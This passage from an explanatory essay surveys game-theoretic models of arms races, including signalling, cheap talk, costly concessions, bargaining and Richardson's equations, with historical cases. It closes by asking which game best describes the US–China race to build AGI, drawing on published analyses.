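This result requires what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition, which is that *F*(*c*)*d* is at least as large as *c* for every possible cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the probability that a government's cost is *c* or less. At each step, there are then enough governments just above the last cutoff to keep the fear growing. When the condition holds, any share of governments that always build, however small, makes a race certain. The condition fails when governments with low costs are rare enough. If *F*(*c*) were (*c*/10)², 0.25% of governments would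 always build, and the reasoning could stop after fear had led only another 0.03% to build. Everyone building would still be an equilibrium, but not the only one.

The fear can spread only if each government is unsure of the other's preferences. Suppose everyone knows that B's cost is 5. B sees only a 5% chance that A will build regardless, which is too low to make B build. A can work this out and hold back as well. One government might therefore prevent the race by making its reluctance to arm obvious, although the model does not show how it could do that.

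### What unenforceable talk can do

Every government in the model, including one that intends to build, wants its rival to hold back, so every government has a reason to sound peaceful. This makes it hard for a reluctant government to reveal its reluctance by announcing it. Baliga and Sjöström prove that under a simple honest scheme, in which governments with low costs say "Hawk" and the rest say "Dove", everyone still builds.

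They found a less obvious arrangement that does work, in which the most and least aggressive governments send the same message. For example, if *μ* is reduced to 0.01 and the other earlier numbers stay the same, one government in a thousand always builds. Both sides would still build for certain without talk, but with talk there is an equilibrium with three types.

| Type | Cost of building | Share | Message | Action |
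|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 0.62 | 6.2% | Dove | Builds |
| Fairly tough | 0.62 to 0.77 | 1.5% | Hawk | Builds unless the rival also said Hawk |
| Normal | Above 0.77 | 92.3% | Dove | Holds back if the rival also said Dove |

A very tough government says Dove because it is going to build weapons and wants an unarmed rival. Its rival stays unarmed 92.3% of the time if the government says Dove, but only 1.5% of the time if the government says Hawk.

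A normal government says Dove and intends to play it. In 6.2% of cases it meets a very tough government posing as a normal one and loses 12, an average loss of about 0.75. Saying Hawk would avoid that loss but would put it in a race with almost every government it met, and it would lose more than 0.77 each time.

A fairly tough government finds weapons cheap enough that it does not want to take the normal government's gamble. It could say Dove and build anyway, but it would then always pay for weapons and gain only 0.01 when its rival was unarmed. If it says Hawk, it learns exactly what the rival will do. When both governments say Hawk, each reveals that it is not the type that always builds, so both can safely hold back. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both build.

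In this example neither side builds in about 85% of meetings, both build in about 3%, and in the remaining 12% a very tough government builds while a normal one holds back. As *μ* approaches zero, so does the chance of a race. The messages work because they remove the fairly tough governments from the group that says Dove. Fear had spread through those governments to the normal ones, which have no reason to build out of fear once the fairly tough governments are gone from the group.

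Talk does not protect normal governments from deception. According to Baliga and Sjöström, this is true of any arrangement in which talk prevents an otherwise certain arms race, because a government that always builds will never reveal itself. The model also does not imply that governments will find the good arrangement. They may ignore each other's messages, or they may end up in another equilibrium in which talk produces mutual restraint only about half the time.

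Baliga and Sjöström match the three types to historical governments. They treat Britain as a sincere dove when it sought a naval agreement with Germany in 1912, and Hitler as an insincere one when he agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's. Their example of a hawk is Ronald Reagan, who denounced the Soviet Union and later signed successful arms treaties with it. Reagan fits the model poorly, because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was sending conciliatory messages by the time of the treaties, and in the model's equilibrium a hawk who meets a dove gets an arms race.

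Whether talk helps also depends on how likely the game is to be a stag hunt. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, each side arms regardless of what it believes about the other, so better information doesn't change what either side does. Baliga and Sjöström add that a large advantage from striking first makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely.

### Concessions that an aggressor would not make

Talking requires no sacrifice, so a hostile government can imitate a peaceful one. A concession may be harder to imitate, but a rival learns nothing about a state's intentions from a concession that a hostile state would also make. Kydd found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

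In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain and test a two-round version of Kydd's model. Benign states have stag hunt preferences, with R = 2, T = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. Hostile states have prisoner's dilemma preferences, with R = 1, T = 2 and the same P and S. Each state knows its own type and believes the other is benign with probability *t*. The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by *α*, so a small *α* means little is at stake in the first round.

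A hostile state that cooperates in the first round gives up *α*, whatever the other side does. In return, it may deceive a benign rival into cooperating in the second round, which is worth 2 with probability *t*. So it will not imitate a benign state if *α* is at least 2*t*.

A benign state has more to gain from cooperating in the first round. It gains *α* if the other side is benign and loses *α* if the other side is hostile. Cooperating also makes mutual cooperation possible in the second round, which is worth 2 and happens with probability *t*. When *t* is below one half, a benign state cooperates if *α* is no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). Between these limits only benign states cooperate, so they can identify each other.

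| Initial trust (*t*) | Smallest stakes that deter imitation | Largest stakes a benign state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Kydd concluded that some suitable concession exists however little the two sides trust each other. The table supports this, but it also shows that the range of workable stakes narrows as trust falls. With 40% trust, the largest workable stakes are five times the smallest. With 5% trust, they are only 11% larger, so a government that cannot measure trust or stakes that precisely will probably choose a concession outside the range. This complicates the advice to make concessions in small steps. Small steps limit A's losses, but B learns nothing from a step so small that a hostile state would take it too.

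Kydd applied his theory to Gorbachev's policy at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. A government planning to invade western Europe would have needed these forces, but one that only wanted to defend itself could do without many of them.

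Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory with 321 people, almost all of them students, who played for small sums of money. The computer assigned each player a benign or hostile role and told both players the probability that their partner was benign. As Kydd's theory predicts, pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Of the cooperative first moves, less than 60% came from benign players at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, and players' guesses about their partners followed the same trend.

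But cooperation was much less common than the model predicts. When the initial chance of a benign partner was one in three, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even at intermediate stakes. This shortfall is serious because Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured the theory. It lends some support to offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other. However, the participants were students who stood to lose a few cents, so the results are weak evidence of how governments behave when they risk invasion.

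### When the expectation of arming restrains

Now suppose both sides have chicken preferences, with T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 0. Holding back is better than arming when *q* is below

(S − P)/[(T − R) + (S − P)],

which is again 2/3. The number is the same as in the stag hunt, but the rule is reversed. A side holds back if it is worried enough that its rival will arm.

Suppose B is 75% sure A will hold back, and A then makes a show of firmness that lowers B's estimate to 50%.

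| B's estimate that A will hold back | B with stag hunt preferences | B with chicken preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Holds back | Arms |
| 50% | Arms | Holds back |

Firmness provokes a rival in stag hunt but restrains one in chicken. A reassuring gesture that raised the rival's estimate of the chance of cooperation from 50% to 75% would have the opposite effects.

In chicken, Jervis writes, a state may try to convince its rival that it will not back down by committing itself publicly, cutting off communication, appearing irrational or pretending not to understand the danger. Threatening to end a shared benefit can give a state the same leverage as a shared danger. In the 1960s Charles de Gaulle won concessions from France's partners by threatening to break up the Common Market, which they valued too much to lose. But if both sides commit themselves at once, they get P. Jervis also warns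 that if the rival does not regard P as its worst outcome, coercion will probably fail in the short run and, in the long run, convince the rival that the state is aggressive.

The effect of better defences also depends on the game. They raise S, A's payoff from holding back while B arms. In the stag hunt, this makes A more willing to hold back, and B, knowing this, can hold back too. In chicken, raising A's S from 2 to 2.5 also makes A more willing to hold back, but this encourages B to arm because B expects A to give way. A might therefore do better to hide how well it could cope with a defeat.

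Downs and colleagues do not include chicken among their models of arms races, but a rivalry can include chicken-like contests, such as a dispute over who will be first to put missiles or troops in a new place.

### Complements, substitutes and the cost of conflict

In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2017) use two terms from economics for this difference. Hawkish actions are strategic complements if a side gains more from them when its rival is more likely to act hawkishly, as in a stag hunt, and strategic substitutes if it gains less, as in chicken. They examine what makes a conflict one or the other.

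In the model, two states each hold part of a disputed territory, and each decides whether to challenge the existing division by claiming more. Challenging lowers a state's payoff by an amount that only that state knows. If both challenge, they fight, and each has an even chance of winning all the territory. If only one challenges, the other can concede or fight, and the challenger wins a fight with probability *σ*. When *σ* is above one half, moving first is an advantage. The challenger's best claim is the largest one its rival would concede.

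For example, suppose each side starts with half the territory and values its share at the square root of its size, so losing half hurts more than gaining half helps. With *σ* at 0.9, the gains from challenging, before subtracting the cost of the challenge, are as follows.

| | Fighting costs each side 0.05 | Fighting costs each side 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the rival also challenges | 0.40 | 0.10 |
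| Gain if the rival does not challenge | 0.29 | 0.29 |

When the cost of fighting is low, a challenge is worth more against a rival that also challenges, because a state that waits will lose almost everything. A government whose cost of challenging is 0.35 then has stag hunt preferences. When the cost of fighting is high, avoiding a fight matters most, so a government whose cost of challenging is 0.2 has chicken preferences and will challenge only if it expects no resistance.

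More generally, Baliga and Sjöström found that the actions are complements when the cost of conflict is low and the first-mover advantage is large, and substitutes otherwise. This result depends on both sides disliking losses more than they like equal gains. If both sides regard the territory as indivisible, perhaps for religious reasons, a large first-mover advantage produces chicken instead.

This is compatible with their earlier remark that a large first-strike advantage makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely, though the two seem to conflict. In the left column of the table, a government whose challenge costs less than 0.29 will challenge whatever its rival does. The actions are still complements, since the government gains more from challenging a hawkish rival, but no message will change its choice. Talk can help only if enough governments have higher costs.

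Baliga and Sjöström found that making conflict more costly does not always discourage challenges. Suppose *σ* is 0.6 and each government's cost of challenging is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5.

| Cost of fighting | Largest claim the rival will concede | Chance that each side challenges | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 91% of the territory | 38% | 14.6% |
| 0.20 | 96% | 41% | 16.4% |
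| 0.40 | 100% | 42% | 17.9% |
| 0.48 | 100% | 38% | 14.4% |

At first, if a fight would be more destructive, a challenged state concedes more to avoid it. Challengers therefore gain more and challenges become more common, and fights occur when both sides challenge at once. Once a state would concede everything, a challenger has nothing more to gain, and making fights even more destructive discourages challenges. Baliga and Sjöström connect this with the old puzzle that nuclear weapons may prevent all-out war while encouraging smaller provocations. They cite Pakistan's use of armed groups against India under the protection of its nuclear weapons. The figures in the table describe only this example, but they show why a government cannot assume that a more destructive weapon will make its rival more cautious.

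The model also has an exception to the rule that toughness helps in chicken and harms in a stag hunt. Suppose A lowers its cost of fighting, perhaps by building missile defences. If fighting was so costly that A would have conceded everything, the rule holds. The investment helps A in chicken, because B becomes more cautious, and backfires in a stag hunt, because B becomes more aggressive. But if A would already have fought rather than concede everything, the investment reduces what B can demand. B then gains less from a challenge, so A benefits in both games.

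The two games also differ in who can change the outcome. In Baliga and Sjöström's 2012 model, hawkish extremists can start a conflict by spreading fear when actions are complements, but not when they are substitutes. With substitutes, pacifists can change the outcome by persuading one side to back down, which prevents a fight but leaves the side that backs down worse off.

### Combining a threat with a promise

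Governments have made mistakes in both directions. At the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson argued that only a country planning aggression had reason to object to it. Jervis cites this as a failure to see that defensive measures might frighten others. In the 1930s British leaders made the opposite mistake, treating Hitler as a ruler with limited grievances whom concessions would satisfy.

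A government unsure which kind of rival it faces can try to make its own choice depend on the rival's. If B believes that A will match its choice, B has to choose between mutual arming (P) and mutual restraint (R). B will then hold back if it has stag hunt, chicken or prisoner's dilemma preferences, but not if it has deadlock preferences.

How easily A can convince B that it will hold back if B does, and arm if B arms, depends on A's own preferences. In a stag hunt, A wants to do what it says. In a prisoner's dilemma, B can believe the threat to arm but may doubt the promise to hold back, because A would gain by arming while B held back. In chicken, B may doubt both, because A would rather arm if B holds back and hold back if B arms.

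Making threats and promises credible can take a lot of effort, as the Cuban missile crisis shows. President Kennedy backed his threat with a naval blockade and visible preparations for an invasion, and his promise with a public pledge not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev also reassured Kennedy. When he indicated that he was ready to withdraw the Soviet missiles, he told Kennedy that his government knew it could not successfully attack the United States, which meant that Kennedy had no reason to strike first.

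## What do two-by-two games leave out?

A government that chooses a policy by deciding which two-by-two game it is in treats the rivalry as one choice between arming and holding back, with only one form of mutual restraint, and ignores the possibility that someone will use the weapons. Several political scientists have argued that these simplifications make some of the resulting advice wrong.

### Rivals who can respond

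Many writers have used the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt to argue that much international conflict comes from anarchy (the absence of any authority above states) rather than from aggressive governments. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, replied that both games are usually inadequate models of international cooperation. Governments can usually watch each other and respond, but a game with a single round doesn't allow this. Wagner showed that two sides with prisoner's dilemma preferences can cooperate within a single game if it consists of an indefinite series of moves, because each can hold back for as long as the other does.

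If he is right, anarchy alone does not explain why two states that both prefer restraint would keep arming for decades. An analyst then has to ask whether the states do prefer restraint, which is consistent with Wagner's advice to consider deadlock.

Downs, Rocke and Siverson address this by making each round only as long as a state needs to respond. With the payoffs used earlier for reciprocity, permanent retaliation deters a government from cheating only if it gives the next round's payoff at least 50% of the weight of the current one. A government that gives next year's payoff only 40% of the weight of this year's therefore cheats in a game of yearly rounds. If its rival can respond within a week, the rounds are weekly, and the same government gives next week's payoff about 98% of the weight of this week's, so it does not cheat.

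This reply saves the model but makes the game's name less informative. "Prisoner's dilemma" describes the payoffs of one week, while the rivalry as a whole is a repeated game in which restraint and permanent racing can both be stable. The analyst also cannot choose the length of a round freely, because it depends on how long a response takes. If a navy needs three years to build a battleship, its rounds last three years, even if its spies report within days that a rival has started building one.

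### Agreeing on terms before enforcing them

A two-by-two table has one cell for mutual restraint, but negotiators have to choose among different terms that would all fit in it. At Washington in 1921, fleet ratios of 10:10:7 and 10:10:6 would both have counted as restraint, but the difference mattered a good deal to Japan.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon argues that nearly all problems of cooperation require states first to bargain over which agreement to adopt and then to enforce it against the temptation to cheat. Arms control is therefore normally both a coordination problem and a prisoner's dilemma, so it makes little sense to ask which one it is. Fearon adds that scholars who try to identify which game states are playing put most of their theory into debatable judgements about preferences and what counts as cooperating.

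His model has two possible agreements, and each side prefers a different one. Until one side concedes, both are worse off for having no agreement. This stage is a war of attrition, which the side willing to wait longer wins. After a concession, the two sides play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen agreement, in which cheating triggers permanent retaliation.

The enforcement stage leads to a familiar condition. Let *r* be the discount rate, so that a payoff *t* years away has the weight e^(−*rt*), and let *L* be the number of years a side can cheat before the other responds. The agreement holds if, for both sides,

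e^(−*rL*) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This is the earlier condition on *d*^*k*, with time running continuously. A lower *r* gives future payoffs more weight and makes the condition easier to meet. But R now depends on the terms of the agreement. The side with the worse terms has the smaller R and so is more tempted to cheat, which makes lopsided agreements the hardest to enforce, other things equal.

In the bargaining stage, patience has the opposite effect. The winner gets the better terms every year from then on, so a patient government values winning more. It also loses less by conceding next year instead of now. Both sides therefore hold out longer. If the better terms are worth *G* more per year than the worse ones, and the two sides together lose *C* a year by waiting instead of accepting the worse terms, the average wait is *G*/(*rC*).

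In Fearon's numerical example, *G* is 1 and each side loses 5 a year by waiting, so *C* is 10. The table adds the assumption that a side that cheats gets 2 a year until the other side responds.

| Discount rate | Longest delay in responding that the agreement can survive | Average time spent holding out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 years | 10 weeks |
| 10% | 12.5 years | 1 year |
| 2% | 63 years | 5 years |

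Each time the discount rate falls to a fifth of its previous value, the agreement can tolerate detection delays five times as long, and it takes five times as long to negotiate.

These waiting times come from the equilibrium with the most delay, and in other equilibria one side may concede at once. The result also depends on there being only two possible agreements. When each side knows the other's costs and can propose any compromise, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. Delay can return when each side is unsure how much the other can bear, because waiting then shows that a side can hold out. Fearon's own version with private costs gives an average delay of about 1/*r*, or ten years at a discount rate of 10%. This figure is too high because it is the average time the more stubborn side would have waited. The talks end when the other side gives way, which by his formula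 takes about three years. The delay still grows as *r* falls.

Fearon reads the 1950s arms race as a bargaining problem. As evidence, he cites a June 1955 memo in which Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. An official who reasoned this way would reject most of the Soviet offers that an official with deadlock preferences would reject.

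The model also shows why the record of negotiations can understate the fear of cheating. Governments have little reason to bargain seriously over a deal they could not enforce. The United States and the Soviet Union spent years arguing about inspections for a complete ban on nuclear tests, then in 1963 agreed to ban only tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory. Once satellites could monitor missile launchers, the two governments began serious talks on limiting launchers and argued mainly about numbers. A historian who studies only serious negotiations will find little fear of cheating, because that fear kept other serious negotiations from starting.

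Fearon's argument weakens, but does not refute, the claim that each game needs its own policy. His two stages apply only if both sides prefer some available agreement to none. A rival with deadlock preferences does not, so deadlock remains a separate case. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt become more alike, because in both games the sides must agree on terms, and reciprocity does not help them choose which terms.

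A deadline can help two sides agree on terms. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the main concessions came just before the American negotiators' authority expired in 1967. The sides may also settle on an obvious dividing point, such as equal numbers. Poor terms should be easier to accept if the agreement lasts only a few years, but each side then also has less to lose by cheating towards the end.

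### Weapons that accumulate

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each round starts afresh, as if last year's tanks had vanished. An older model does keep count of them. Lewis Richardson, a British meteorologist, described an arms race with two equations for the speed at which each state's stock of weapons grows. If the two states react in the same way, they are

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *fx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *kx* − *fy* + *h*.

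Here *x* and *y* are the two states' stocks of weapons, *k* is how strongly each state reacts to the other's weapons, and *f* is the "fatigue" caused by the burden of its own weapons. The "grievances" *g* and *h* make a dissatisfied state build weapons even when its neighbour is unarmed.

If *f* is larger than *k*, the race levels off. With *f* = 1 and both grievances at 10, each state ends up with 20 weapons if *k* is 0.5 and with 100 if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the build-up never stops. Arlt (2018) notes in *Arms Races and the Onset of War* that Richardson identified such a runaway race with war but did not model any decision to fight. Richardson's states react at fixed rates and make no decisions, so the equations can represent a treaty or a change of government only as an unexplained change in one of the constants.

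In the unpublished draft *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) set out to combine elements that earlier models had treated separately. In each period, two states choose whether to build another unit of arms, see what the other has done, and then choose whether to attack. Weapons last forever. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many weapons as the defender, and the loser drops out of the game.

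Suppose both states have *n* units and one builds another before the other can respond. It can now win if its *n* + 1 units are at least *m* times the other's *n*. Neither state can profit from such a surprise once *n* is greater than 1/(*m* − 1).

| Advantage an attacker needs (*m*) | Units each state builds before stopping |
|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 3 |
| 1.1 to 1 | 11 |

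If conquest is attractive enough and arms are cheap enough, both states build up to this level and then stop without fighting. An agreement to stay below it would fail because a state whose rival cheated would lose a war and be unable to retaliate. Tit-for-tat works only if a state that suffers S in one round can retaliate in the next. Fearon concludes that in this model arms control has no role in preventing the build-up.

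Verification still matters because it affects how many weapons each side needs. Suppose an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's tanks and a state can build 100 tanks before its neighbour responds. Each state then needs more than 200 tanks to be safe from a surprise attack. If inspections reduce the hidden output to 25, each needs only slightly more than 50. When neither state knows whether the other wants conquest, however, faster monitoring can make a peaceful state more willing to build, because each step costs it less.

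Treaties can also help two states reduce their forces. Suppose that each needed four units for safety, but better defences or more modest territorial aims now make three enough. A state that cut alone might tempt the other to attack, but both could safely cut together. They would have a reason to do so if weapons were expensive to maintain, though Fearon leaves this cost out of his main model.

An expected arms race can cause a war before it begins if the stable level of weapons is too expensive to reach. In one of Fearon's examples, the stronger side would probably win a war but might not, and two states build three units each and stop. When he makes a lead in weapons more decisive, the stable level rises to six units each, and two states that start with no weapons would rather fight at even odds than pay for the build-up.

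Rivals with different aims behave differently. Fearon pairs a state that wants territory with one that wants only security, and finds that neither can be certain whether the other will build. In five numerical examples, when the security-seeking state had built one unit and the other none, the race ended peacefully more than 97% of the time and in war at most about 1.5% of the time. Once both had built, the chance of war rose to between 2% and 46%, depending on the example. The security-seeking state usually ended up with more weapons, so an observer who judged the states' aims by the size of their arsenals would usually misidentify the aggressive one.

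Agreements have a larger role in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018), which models arms as also influencing how two states settle other disputes. The states can cooperate by limiting their military competition, but only up to a "war constraint", beyond which attack would become worthwhile. The cost of arming helps determine where that limit falls, because a state that spends more on deterrence has less left to enjoy in peace and therefore less reason to keep the peace.

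For example, suppose B has an income of 100 a year, victory over A would be worth 160 a year, and defeat would leave B with nothing. If B spends 20 on arms, peace is worth 80, and B attacks if its chance of winning is above 50%. If B spends 36, peace is worth only 64, and B attacks if its chance is above 40%. A then has to buy more weapons to deter B, which makes peace worth less to A as well. In the spirals described by Jervis and by Baliga and Sjöström, states arm because they doubt each other's intentions. Here they can arm without such doubts, so reassurance would not help, but an agreement to spend less could make peace more valuable to both.

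### When a build-up comes before a settlement

Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* models the hawkish view of arms races, in which two states have a real conflict of interest and at least one is unsure whether the other can bear the cost of building arms. Arlt groups the article with models in which states bargain over a disputed issue. In these models, the race affects the terms of the bargain and reveals information that the two sides need to reach an agreement.

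In a hypothetical dispute, A and B both claim a region worth 100. With equal forces they would divide it evenly, but if A were clearly stronger, A would get 70. A build-up would cost A 6. Matching the build-up would cost B 5 if its economy is strong and 30 if its economy is weak, and only B knows which it is.

If A knew that B was strong, it would not build, because B would match it and the division would stay the same. If both knew that B was weak, they could settle on 70 for A without any new weapons. But a weak B has an incentive to claim that it is strong. A therefore builds if it thinks the chance that B is weak is above 30%, since building costs 6 and gains A 20 if B is weak. A strong B matches the build-up to protect its 20, while a weak B gives up the 20 because matching would cost 30. Once B has responded, both sides know the terms on which they can settle.

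The build-up does not necessarily make war more likely. If war would produce the same division on average but lower each side's payoff by 15, both would rather settle. States sometimes fight because they misjudge each other's strength, and the race gives them better evidence of it. But the race can also change the balance of power. If A's lead will soon be overwhelming and A cannot promise not to exploit it, B may attack while it still has a chance of winning.

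The dispute over medium-range missiles in Europe followed a similar sequence. NATO began deploying new American missiles in late 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks, and in 1987 the two governments agreed to abolish that class of missile. This only weakly supports the hawkish view, since Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime and may have wanted an agreement for other reasons.

Osgood expected an early concession by A to reassure B, and it may do so if B doubts A's intentions. But if B doubts A's ability to pay for weapons, the same concession may look like a sign that A is running out of money, and B may demand more.

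### Which conclusions survive

The advice about deadlock still holds, because a deadlock rival has no reason to accept an arms-only treaty in any of these models. But identifying such a rival is harder than it appears in the simple games, because other states may also reject reasonable offers. A state that needs a minimum force for its safety should accept a higher ceiling, and one that doubts its rival can keep building should become more flexible once the rival has shown that it can. If a government still refuses after being offered a higher ceiling and better terms, seeing that its rival can keep building, and facing a firm deadline, deadlock becomes a much more likely explanation.

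Reciprocity can also still work, but in fewer cases. The formulas for it apply if the victim of one round of cheating can still retaliate. Two countries with missile submarines that would survive a surprise attack can meet this condition. Two neighbours with small armies and fast tanks may not, and for them an arms ceiling high enough to rule out a quick victory is safer than near-total disarmament. Scrapping weapons above that ceiling may still save both countries money.

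The case for quick detection is stronger in Fearon's 2011 model, because there it also reduces the forces each side needs. Better defences help in the stag hunt and in Fearon's model too, although they can encourage a rival with chicken preferences to arm. A government that cannot tell whether its rival has prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt preferences can therefore start with inspections and defensive weapons and learn more about the rival later.

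The models weaken the common assumption that a long build-up shows a failure to cooperate. Two states may be building towards a level at which neither can win by a surprise attack, or finding out which of them can afford to continue. To distinguish these cases from a race that both would gain by ending now, an analyst needs to know how large a lead an attacker needs, how quickly each side can respond, and what each knows about the other's finances. The order of the payoffs T, R, P and S doesn't include this information.

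## Which game is the AI race?

Writers who apply these games to artificial intelligence mostly agree on who is racing but not on how the racers rank the outcomes. The two sides are usually the United States and China, and sometimes two companies. They compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most or all intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. "Arming" means building such a system as fast as possible. Holding back can mean building it more slowly or not at all, and this difference explains some of the disagreement about rankings.

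A state that builds a very powerful AI system may lose control of it, whereas a state that launches a battleship before its rival does not usually have to fear its own ship. How much each side fears losing control of its own AI system affects T, and this can change which game they are playing.

### The case for racing

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. The same year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a race to AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, trace this position to four assumptions:

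- developers can build AGI soon;
- whoever controls it while its rivals do not can dominate them;
- a nation's security depends on who gets that power;
- some other state is racing or is likely to start.

They model the view as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, and then argue against it.

Supporters of racing also argue that getting AGI earlier is better because it could cure diseases and raise living standards. Anyone who gives this enough weight will rank P above R and so have deadlock preferences. Another argument is that a pause would also delay safety research, because researchers need advanced systems to study and to help with their work.

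As in older arms races, the fact that both sides are hurrying does not show which game they are playing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, goes further, arguing that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". She admits this is hard to convey when the people involved say they are racing and act as if they are.

### When acceleration pays

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B from adopting the technology afterwards. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming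 first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by

*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(A − B).

In this report's notation, the payoffs are R = (A + B)/2, T = R + *g* − *c*, P = R − *c* and S = R − *g* − *c*. If *g* is larger than *c*, T exceeds R and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *g* is smaller than *c*, Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game, and its payoff ordering, R > T > P > S, is that of a stag hunt.

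Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and *x* is 30%, so that *g* is 16.

| Cost of acceleration (*c*) | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 46 | 60 | 30 | 14 | Stag hunt |

In the stag hunt, the confidence a country needs in its rival's restraint is *g*/*c*, or 53% here. If *c* doubled to 60, 27% would be enough. Despite their report's title, Abraham and colleagues do not estimate *g* or *c*, so they leave open which game the United States and China are playing.

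Deadlock cannot occur in this model because R always exceeds P by *c*. Someone is certain to develop AGI either way, and when both countries accelerate, neither improves its chance of coming first, so the race only adds danger. Holding back is also a modest commitment here, since a country that holds back can still win the prize.

The model also assumes that a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger created by the first. A country whose rival is accelerating therefore gains no safety by staying slow, which is why P is always above S. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change without this assumption. For example, if the second country's acceleration lowered both sides' payoffs by a further 20, P would fall to 30 in the first row of the table, turning that game into chicken, and to 10 in the second, turning that one into harmony.

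They cite the 1985 article by Downs and colleagues among works showing how two countries can lock themselves into outcomes that neither can escape alone. Unlike that article, their model gives both countries the same payoffs and the same beliefs about risk.

### Many rounds, but only one finish

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, which ends the game. Let *m* be the chance that a round passes without AGI. If each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, and nothing else of value happens in the meantime, restraint holds when

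*c* ≥ (1 − *m*)*g*.

When *c* is 10 and *g* is 16, the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma, but the two sides can sustain restraint in repeated play if the chance of AGI in each round is at most 62.5%. A side that cheats benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives before the rival responds.

Slow detection gives a cheater more time. If the rival takes *k* rounds to respond, 1 − *m*^*k* replaces 1 − *m* in the formula. Restraint holds with a delay of up to nine rounds when the chance of AGI is 10% per round, but only one round when it is 40%. Inspections that would be fast enough while AGI is distant may therefore be too slow when it is close.

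The countries also earn returns on ordinary AI products while they wait for AGI. Abraham and colleagues find that when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, restraint is stable if these returns are higher when both countries hold back than when both accelerate. Returns could easily be lower under restraint, since faster development may bring better products sooner. If mutual acceleration earns each country 1 more per round than mutual restraint, and the chance of AGI is 5% per round, the expected extra income before AGI arrives is 19. This outweighs the cost of 10, so restraint fails. A long wait therefore helps only if the countries do not lose too much income by holding back.

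### Why winning might be dangerous

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two premises of the case for racing: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that if both are true, a race is self-defeating.

The first danger is war. To be decisive, superintelligence would have to overcome a nuclear deterrent, so a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was complete. The project's size would make it hard to hide. Better protection against spies would not remove the danger, because a rival that cannot keep up by stealing the research has more reason to attack.

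A state that avoids war may still lose control of its own AI system. A lead in AI can be decisive only if AI improves too quickly for rivals to catch up, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. Even if those methods work, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over their own country. In the United States, this could destroy the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

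Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer that nobody build superintelligence and would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, and assign payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint (R), 2 for building alone (T), 1 if both build (P) and 0 for holding back alone (S). (Read in the usual order, their table gives the 2 to the state that holds back alone, which would make restraint dominant, but the 2 must go to the state that builds alone to match their text.) With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a state that is more than about 11% confident its rival will do the same.

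Katzke and Futerman argue that verification can be far from perfect because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. But the confidence a state needs also depends on S. If S were −10 instead of 0, the state would need 58% confidence, even though the gap between R and P would be the same. A very low S is plausible because, on their own premises, a state at the mercy of its enemy is in the worst possible position.

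The paper's example shows how this could lead a state to build a superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

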